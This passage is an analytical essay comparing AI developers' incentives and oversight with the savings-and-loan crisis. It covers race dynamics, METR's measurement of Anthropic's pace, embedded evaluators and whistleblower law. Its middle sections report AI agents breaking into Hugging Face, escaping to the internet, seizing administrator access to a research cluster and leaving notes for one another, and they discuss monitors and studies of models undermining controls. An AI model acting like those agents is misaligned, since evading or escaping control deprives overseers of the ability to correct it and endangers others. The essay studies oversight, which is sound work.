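The developer carries on because halting would cost it 40, even though it would save everyone else 490. It would still carry on if the chance of disaster were 20%, because halting benefits it only when that chance is above 25%. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would halt once the chance passed 0.5%. Making the company ten times more valuable doesn't change the 25% threshold, provided that halting still costs it a quarter of its value.

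Unlike the thrift's owner, who gambles because there is nothing left to lose, this developer has 150 to lose. It carries on because its liability is capped and its competitors make halting expensive.

The example's figures don't account for fear. A thrift owner risked bankruptcy or prison, while people who run AI companies say the harm could kill them too. That fear should make them more cautious than the example suggests, unless they think a rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

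The cap also matters less for harm that a developer could afford. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic was valued at more than that in November. For a disaster of this size, whether a court would make the company pay matters more than the cap.

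### What rivals do to the choice

Halting is expensive in the example partly because rivals continue. Suppose there are two such developers. If both halted, each would be worth 195. If only one halted, the other would gain customers and be worth 240, or 0.95 × 240 = 228 after allowing for the risk of disaster. The table shows one developer's expected worth.

| | Rival halts | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
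| Developer halts | 195 | 150 |
| Developer carries on | 228 | 190 |

The developer does better by carrying on, whatever the rival does. Both therefore carry on and get 190 each, although they would get 195 each if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is also what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the industry's position.

The dilemma depends on how much a developer could gain by carrying on alone. If the company would be worth less than about 205 in that case, its expected value would be below 195, and it would halt if it trusted its rival to do the same. Anthropic has described its own position similarly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that the company would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did so too, because a halt by one company would only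 change who leads. If Anthropic means this, it needs a way to check on its rivals and, if the gain from cheating is large, somebody to punish those that cheat.

Employees describe the same pressure. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity in September that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). People can sincerely believe that their rivals are less responsible, but when two rivals believe this about each other, at least one of them must be wrong.

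Halting costs a company more when it is preparing to sell shares, because a halt would reduce what buyers will pay. Anthropic filed confidentially in June and listed in November, and Nolan reports that OpenAI was preparing an offering at a valuation of more than $1tn, probably for 2027. An offering could also let owners sell their shares before a failure they knew about came to light, which would be closer to looting. There is no evidence that anyone has done this.

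Commitments to buy computing power could be more dangerous, because they could put a solvent developer in the thrift's position without any change in its technology. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4tn over eight years. That averages $175bn a year, many times its revenue at the time. Suppose the developer in the example owed so much for data centres that halting would bankrupt it. Halting would then be worth nothing to its owners, while carrying on would be worth 200 × 0.1 = 20 even with a 90% chance of disaster. OpenAI's commitments don't show that it is in this position, because companies can renegotiate or delay such contracts.

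### How fast Anthropic was moving

The best measurement of what one developer was doing comes from METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a visit to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October by a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

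METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The finding may also not apply to messier work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

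METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been about 18% faster without any extra help from AI and was 90% faster with it. METR was confident that growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might come soon.

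The faster its rivals improve, the further a developer falls behind when it stops. If they are improving at twice the old rate, a three-month halt sets it back as far as a six-month halt once did.

METR's figures are weaker evidence about what Anthropic wanted. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, in the middle of METR's visit, and most of the period METR measured came before the call, so the company could hardly have changed course in time to affect the result. The figures do show that Anthropic's concern about safety, which it had expressed for years, hadn't stopped it from speeding up.

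The difference between Anthropic's public and private wording is more revealing. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below the company's twofold threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's own indicators. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

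Like a thrift owner, an AI developer has reason to want to be just on the right side of a threshold. In Anthropic's defence, the company thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. It also showed METR the private version and, unlike a thrift, whose examiners reported in confidence, let METR publish the discrepancy, although it had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public.

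Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's conclusions. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is sensible and perhaps even safety-minded, but it also means that the same competition that discourages a developer from halting gives it grounds to keep outsiders from checking how fast it is progressing.

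### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice paused training after an incident, which the developer in the example would not do. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. After another agent reached the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

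eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that the August pause was narrower than it sounds. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. But OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two weeks ended. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of research jobs involving cybersecurity or Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming model, had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, says the work caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

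Two days later OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, as it told reporters in September. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier statement, because a new model's training usually starts well before the reinforcement learning that was on hold. But OpenAI was clearly still continuing its development programme.

Even a developer that cares only about its own value would sometimes pause briefly. Suppose a two-week pause costs the developer in the example 2 and reduces the chance of disaster from 5% to 4%. Its expected value becomes 0.96 × 198 ≈ 190.1, just above the 190 it expects without a pause. If the pause cost 3 instead, the developer would expect only 0.96 × 197 ≈ 189.1 and would carry on, although pausing would still save everyone else about 98 on average. A short pause is therefore weak evidence that a developer would accept a year-long halt.

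OpenAI's September pause is better evidence of restraint than its August pause. The August pause came after an attack on another company had already become public. The September escape did so little damage that outsiders might never have noticed it, yet OpenAI stopped more of its work than it had in August.

The failures before the break-in look more like neglect than a calculated gamble. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in. Later tests indicated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in these evaluations more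 than a hundredfold.

These precautions were available and probably less burdensome than the later delays, so someone weighing the odds carefully would have taken them. Capped liability may still have contributed to their omission, since a company that wouldn't pay for most of a disaster has less reason to make sure nobody forgets the precautions.

In June, responders at OpenAI let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI has since told staff who respond to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule leaves less room for wishful thinking, at least for failures that trigger an alert.

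Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that OpenAI also disclosed much more detail than it was required to, and voluntarily gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, access to information about the attack. The outside researchers wrote 91 pages about it. A thrift owner would not have invited outsiders to report on the thrift's worst loans in such detail.

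The disclosure gave the least detail about OpenAI's own systems. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. The outside researchers didn't investigate what happened after that, and OpenAI says little about it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that the public evidence doesn't rule out that agents left hidden copies running inside the company, though he doubts they did.

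### Asking everyone to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about AI systems that do AI research. The letter warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow progress across the industry.

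Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. By one early count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its AI division, DeepMind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter played down the danger.

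Amodei went further in his September essay, writing that he had become convinced AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or misaligned agents. He argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

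He says explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was to give outside evaluators ongoing access. Limits on the rate of progress would come from agreements, first between companies with government help and eventually between countries. One advantage of coordination, he says, is that developers would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

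The letter and the essay are good evidence that developers understand the danger and the pressure they are under, but poor evidence that they would act against their own interests. In the two-company example, even a purely selfish developer would call for a joint halt, because it would be worth 195 with a halt and expects to be worth only 190 without one.

Some investors are more cynical, according to Platformer, and see the talk of a slowdown as an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition, or as a threat to developers who release their models openly. A slowdown agreed by the current leaders could preserve their lead, and warnings that models are dangerous also advertise how powerful the models are. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at the time. Amodei mentions in his essay that people have accused Anthropic of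 hype and regulatory capture. One theory held that the two companies were behind the July letter, though Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits two advocacy groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

The cynical view explains the calls for joint action fairly well. It explains less well why OpenAI delayed its own research, or why an employee would publicly say that Anthropic has no plan for aligning far more capable systems. A warning can also be true even when the people giving it stand to profit. Healthy thrifts were right to want the insolvent ones closed, but they also had a selfish reason, because insolvent thrifts offered high interest to attract deposits and forced everyone else to pay more.

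### What insiders know and can say

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that staff at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had but were caught in a race to get there first. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after his post.

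Nolan notes that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. This time two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

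A thrift's head of lending probably could not have announced in 1983 that the thrift might well be insolvent and had no plan to recover, and then gone back to work. Depositors above the insurance limit would have withdrawn their money, and the supervisor might have had to act. AI staff can be this frank partly because no one can respond by demanding money from the company that day.

Thrift staff often had more useful information to give an examiner. A loan officer who had seen a false property valuation, for example, could supply the address. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks described a general danger that Anthropic had often acknowledged, rather than a particular failure that it was hiding. The OpenAI staff who saw agents leaving notes for one another in May did know of a particular failure, but the public learned of it only after the attack on Hugging Face, two months later.

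Some employees are still wary of speaking under their own names. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the July letter's signatures, made on its first day, that lists 867 named people and 267 anonymous ones. Nearly a quarter stayed anonymous even though their chief executives were willing to support the letter.

Contracts used to be a clearer obstacle to speaking out. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). OpenAI had also asked departing staff to sign agreements that put their shares at risk if they criticised the company. It dropped this practice in May 2024, after the agreements became public.

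The law has since improved in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Since January 2026, a state law on frontier AI has forbidden developers to silence or punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a manager with power to deal with the danger. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell employees who use it how their reports are being handled.

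These protections are narrow. They cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who stumbled on a problem might not qualify. They don't cover an employee who goes to a newspaper. The employee must also reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law on frontier AI or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, from one incident.

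When Anthropic listed its shares, its staff gained another protection, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which covers employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee who knew that Anthropic had hidden a control failure might be able to use the Act. But the company had already warned investors in its offering documents that it might lose control of its models, which could make it harder to argue that it had deceived them.

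Thrift employees had less protection than AI employees have now during the years when it would have been most useful. Congress did not pass a federal law against retaliation for reporting violations to banking regulators until August 1989, as part of the act that paid for the clean-up. AI employees already have some protection, before any severe failure has been confirmed. But it probably did not cover the people who saw the notes in May, because they would have had to believe that a few messages between agents in a store of software packages could lead to 50 deaths or $1bn of damage, and hardly anyone would have believed that at the time.

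## Whether AI overseers have a thrift supervisor's reasons to wait

Developers have strong reasons to carry on after a failure, so it matters whether anyone outside would make them stop. Thrift supervisors had the power to close insolvent thrifts but seldom used it for years. Economists have offered several explanations for this, some of which fit today's AI overseers much better than others.

### Why supervisors waited

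Edward Kane, who had published the early estimate of the thrifts' hidden losses, blamed regulators' delay on their short time in office. In *The S&L Insurance Mess* (1989), he argued that officials want to leave their posts with a clean record. Closing a thrift brings complaints and an announced loss immediately, while a thrift left open may well fail under a successor. Three chairmen ran the Federal Home Loan Bank Board between 1981 and 1989.

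Suppose an official has two years left in the job, and a concealed insolvency has a 15% chance each year of coming to light by itself. The chance of exposure before the official leaves is 1 − 0.85² ≈ 28%. Even if exposure would bring three times as much blame as closing the thrift today, the official expects less blame from waiting (0.28 × 3 ≈ 0.8, compared with 1).

An official who expects to stay in the job may also delay closing a bank. In *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993), Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor modelled a public that can't see how well a supervisor monitors banks and has to judge the supervisor by results. Suppose half of all supervisors are good, and a bank fails 10% of the time under a good supervisor and 30% of the time under a poor one. Someone who learns of a closure should lower their estimate of the chance that the supervisor is good from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15)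 = 25%. A supervisor who wants to look capable therefore closes too few banks, and banks that expect leniency take more risk.

Thomas Romer and Barry Weingast's *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (1991) put more of the responsibility on Congress, arguing that members were serving their constituents. Nearly every district had thrifts, and their owners knew what a closure would cost them, while most taxpayers did not know they would have to pay. When the administration asked for $15bn to replenish the insurance fund, Congress approved $10.8bn and added provisions that made closures harder.

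The best-known intervention came in April 1987, when five senators met supervisors who were investigating Lincoln Savings in California. Its owner, Charles Keating, had given or raised about $1.3m for the senators' campaigns and causes. The Bank Board later took the case away from the office pursuing it, and Lincoln stayed open until April 1989. Its failure cost about $3bn. Edwin Gray, who chaired the Bank Board until mid-1987, doesn't fit Kane's account very well. He tried to restrain risky growth and hire more examiners, and met resistance from the industry, the White House budget office and Congress.

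Supervisors were also short of money, since the thrifts' insurer couldn't afford to close every insolvent thrift.

In *Too Many to Fail?* (2011), Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç studied bank failures in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s. They found that governments were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. They estimated this likelihood at each point in time and treated other ways a bank could disappear as separate outcomes. The effect remained after they controlled for economic conditions, financial crises and bank size. It was stronger where the government had a large budget deficit, which suggests that the cost of closures was part of the reason.

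### When waiting made sense

Closing an insolvent bank promptly isn't always right. It can destroy what the bank knows about its borrowers, and a government that closes hundreds of banks at once has to sell their property into a falling market.

Supervisors' patience with the largest American banks in the 1980s is probably the best argument for waiting. When Mexico announced in 1982 that it couldn't service its debts, the nine largest banks had lent about 176% of their capital to Latin America. Supervisors didn't make them write down the loans promptly. The banks spent years building up capital from their other business and began to set aside large reserves in 1987, when they could better afford to.

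Whether to wait depends on how many thrifts recover and how much the others lose in the meantime. Suppose closing a group of similar thrifts would cost $100m today, and 29% would recover if left alone, which was the recovery rate by September 1986 among the 222 insolvent thrifts mentioned earlier. Waiting saves money only if the cost of closing the other 71% grows by less than about 41%, since 0.71 × 1.41 ≈ 1. DeGennaro and Thomson found that the cost of delay more than doubled for a different group of thrifts, so waiting was probably a bad bet for that group, though not an absurd one.

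Acting on a false alarm does less harm when the overseer is supervising an AI model than when a thrift supervisor closes a bank, because a developer can restore a withdrawn model the next month, whereas a closed bank rarely reopens. Waiting may still be sensible when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for OpenAI's responders in June, and a few more days of investigation could resolve the ambiguity.

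### What governments can do

An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the export-control order against Anthropic on 12 June was compulsory. It covered the company's two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system.

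In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials wouldn't disclose details of the arrangement. There may be good security reasons for this, since a test can reveal how to misuse a model. But secrecy also protects officials from blame, because outsiders can't tell which warnings the officials saw.

California's SB 53, which also requires the incident reports and employee protections described earlier, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish the safety framework they follow and send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for a violation, but the law gives no state official the power to halt a model.

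The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. These powers mostly concern models that a company offers in Europe, so they are less useful against a system that is still in training or, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, in an internal evaluation.

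Governments also share a small pool of experts. METR provides technical assistance to the AI Office, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and belongs to a consortium organised by the American standards agency. Developers give METR free access to their models. If METR became reluctant to upset a developer, several governments could lose a frank adviser at once.

### Evaluators inside the companies

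Much of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from private evaluators, who until recently often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing that late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it and how staff respond to an alert. An evaluator has to be inside the company to examine these.

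Anthropic has placed six METR employees in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them. The company has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee.

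Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can see this material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic says the evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic's models, does not fit that standard well. When the two companies expanded their partnership in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) said they were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture would therefore lose business if Claude got a bad reputation. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publishing rights than METR, which limits both the harm they could do if biased and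 the good they could do if independent.

Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four more limited projects:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run so far.
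- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI's researchers to monitor and correct training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work. The project is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

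The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, with selected tests and records | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
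| Limits on publication | Redactions in predefined categories | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models | Redactions, and limits on using staff conversations |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | None |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness, because an unreleased research model did most of the damage in July. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes some safeguards. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It will disclose which access requests OpenAI declined, and will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can therefore know of a failure that the public doesn't, much as bank supervisors knew ratings that they kept confidential.

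The limits on staff conversations could also delay recognition. According to Mowshowitz's account of the terms, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that colleagues had seen agents exchanging notes and done nothing, Apollo could look for the notes in the records it may examine. If it couldn't find them and OpenAI refused to confirm the story, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had refused and how the refusal limited its conclusions.

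Employees may also find it hard to start such a conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages.

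OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Apollo remains dissatisfied. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, says in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

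### How the terms have changed

These terms are restrictive, but METR had less freedom before. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in October 2025, METR received unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, but had nobody working inside the company. In its May 2026 review, METR published both its original assessment and a version anticipating Anthropic's revisions, and told readers to prefer the original, so that a company that corrects a report after criticism can't make the criticism look mistaken.

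Companies in the pilot behind the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve the final publication, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required their approval. But METR says its work depends on good relationships with companies, so it avoided inviting prominent comparisons between them and set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. This is a mild version of a bank supervisor's reluctance to upset a bank, though METR was unusually open about it.

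By November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR did so in its assessment of Anthropic's pace, so readers could at least tell that the published case was incomplete.

The August investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much narrower. OpenAI initially planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They had a fixed list of seven questions and could examine only activity between 7 and 13 July. They couldn't run the research model responsible for most of that activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers. OpenAI could also redact the report. A bank examiner who could inspect only one week of a thrift's lending might describe that week accurately without learning whether the thrift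 was solvent.

### The bank examiner comparison

Amodei supported embedded evaluators partly by comparing them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects this comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR works at Anthropic's invitation.

Gyges also questions METR's independence and size. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which has a cash value. Gyges traces $10m of METR's funding through a RAND programme to a philanthropic organisation whose main funders had invested in Anthropic. METR had about 35 employees when Gyges wrote, while Anthropic had thousands.

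The funding objection seems weaker than the others. METR raised about $71m in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so its survival probably didn't depend on a $10m grant. The free computing is a more serious concern, because the Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 worth at OpenAI's usual prices, which a smaller evaluator might have been unable to afford.

Public supervisors also have social ties to the firms they oversee. After the 2008 crisis the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he reported in 2009 that its staff were too deferential to banks. Having many examiners doesn't guarantee success. In 2012 about 110 federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase, according to The New York Times, while one trading unit ran up losses that eventually exceeded $6bn. If 110 examiners can miss a loss of that size,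 it is unreasonable to expect six people to find every failure at Anthropic.

The remaining objection, lack of authority, is the most serious. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that companies build and decide, while evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything. They want a supervisor who can stop a developer. They would test any claim to that power by asking for a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, and the answer might be that nobody has stopped anything yet.

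They also note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and only later became binding by statute. They propose a similar progression for AI. A developer would first publish who holds each power, then give an outsider a contractual right to stop it, and finally a law would make the arrangement compulsory. On this view, METR's weak position may be an early stage of real supervision. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Whether that proposal includes any power to stop a developer will be more informative than the comparison with bank examiners.

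### Which reasons apply to AI

Short tenure should give an official less reason to wait when failures surface quickly. If the insolvency in the earlier example had a 50% chance of being exposed each year, the official would face a 75% chance of exposure within two years, and waiting would bring more than twice the expected blame of acting. Most of the break-ins of 2026 became public within months. But an official could still hope to leave office before anyone discovered that a model had been quietly doing poor safety research.

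An overseer's reputation gives it a reason to wait if it has already vouched for a model. California's officials don't approve models, so they have little to retract. The American government's pre-release access could create the problem that Boot and Thakor described if officials came to be seen as having cleared every model they tested. Evaluators have a stronger incentive not to wait, since exposing a failure shows that they are competent. That incentive is weaker when the failure is in something they previously assessed as low-risk, unless they had said, as METR did, that their methods might miss a higher risk.

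Congress has less reason to protect AI developers than it had to protect thrifts, because few districts have an AI developer. But AI money matters in politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100m to oppose what it considered excessive regulation. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20m to an opposing group. In September METR's president testified to the Senate about the summer's incidents, so at least some members were asking for more information, which is not how Congress treated the examiners at Lincoln.

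Withdrawing a model would not trigger a government insurance payout, so one of the main causes of the thrift delay is absent. Withdrawal would still hurt users, including governments. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200m each. An official who wanted to halt a model the armed forces relied on might meet resistance from another part of the government. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that governments may depend on these companies for investment and taxes.

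The effect that Brown and Dinç found could well recur among AI overseers. Developers use similar methods, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported break-ins during 2026. If one company's control failure also affected every other leading model, an overseer would have to choose between halting the industry and tolerating the failure. Withdrawing a single model would be easier, as long as customers could switch to another.

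AI officials worry that intervening would help China, and may tolerate a risk at home to preserve a lead. Thrift supervisors didn't have to worry that closing a thrift would strengthen the Soviet Union. But the rivalry with China can also encourage intervention, because an official who fears that China could obtain a dangerous model has a reason to restrict it. The June order used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals.

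Overseers, especially private evaluators, also have a reason to wait because they need access to developers' information. An overseer who criticises a developer too sharply may get less information next time. A government can compel disclosure if it has the legal power, but it still needs people who can interpret what it receives, and many of those people work for the developers.

The June order is the best evidence that overseers don't always wait. Officials acted soon after release, without an injured party to force them, and the restriction lasted only 19 days. They may have acted so readily because the order cost much less than closing a thrift. The order is weaker evidence about how they would treat a company they favoured. Although the administration also put pressure on OpenAI, it had already been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of Anthropic's models.

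### A rule that limits the choice to wait

Congress tried to reduce bank supervisors' discretion after the thrift crisis. The FDIC Improvement Act of December 1991 introduced prompt corrective action, which ties compulsory steps to a bank's capital. The law uses several capital measures. The simplest compares capital with total assets:

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
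|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or limits on interest rates |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | A receiver, generally within 90 days |

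The last category uses tangible capital, which excludes goodwill. Supervisors can postpone the final step, but they must justify the delay. The aim is to close a bank while it still has some capital left, so that the insurer loses little or nothing.

Capital at the thrift in the opening example would have dropped below 4% of assets in under four months. After a year the thrift would have had $1.5m of capital on its books against $100m of assets, and supervisors would generally have had to close it within another 90 days, much faster than in the 1980s. But the rule would have relied on book value, and by then the thrift's assets were already worth about $30m less than its debts. The insurer would still have lost that money, though it would have avoided the later gambles.

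The record since 1991 is similarly mixed. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques (2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios after the law without taking on more credit risk to compensate, so the threat of compulsory action seems to have worked. The 2008 crisis was a much harder test, and 465 banks failed from 2008 through 2012. Government auditors concluded in *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) that the rule hadn't prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund. Every bank that went through the process because of falling capital and then failed caused a loss, and these losses were comparable, relative to assets, to those at failed banks that hadn't gone through it.

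The auditors' main explanation was that a bank's capital falls only after its loans and earnings have deteriorated. They recommended considering other triggers as well. The same weakness appeared later at Silicon Valley Bank, which still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed. The rule gave supervisors less room to ignore a bad capital ratio, but a bank could be in trouble while its ratio still looked good.

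### What could trigger a rule for AI

Prompt corrective action is difficult to copy for AI because a compulsory rule needs a trigger that an outsider can measure. Cotra thinks reducing the risk of losing control will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, but that companies' present claims are too vague to support them. When METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, both organizations still agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. A rule tied to that threshold might have forced a halt that neither thought the danger justified, or let Anthropic continue if it won a dispute over the measurement.

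An unreliable trigger would also produce many unnecessary halts. Suppose 2% of models have a serious control failure, and a test flags 90% of those models but also 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 98. About 84% of compulsory halts would be mistakes, so developers would have good grounds to demand exceptions, and supervisors who granted them would soon be deciding case by case again.

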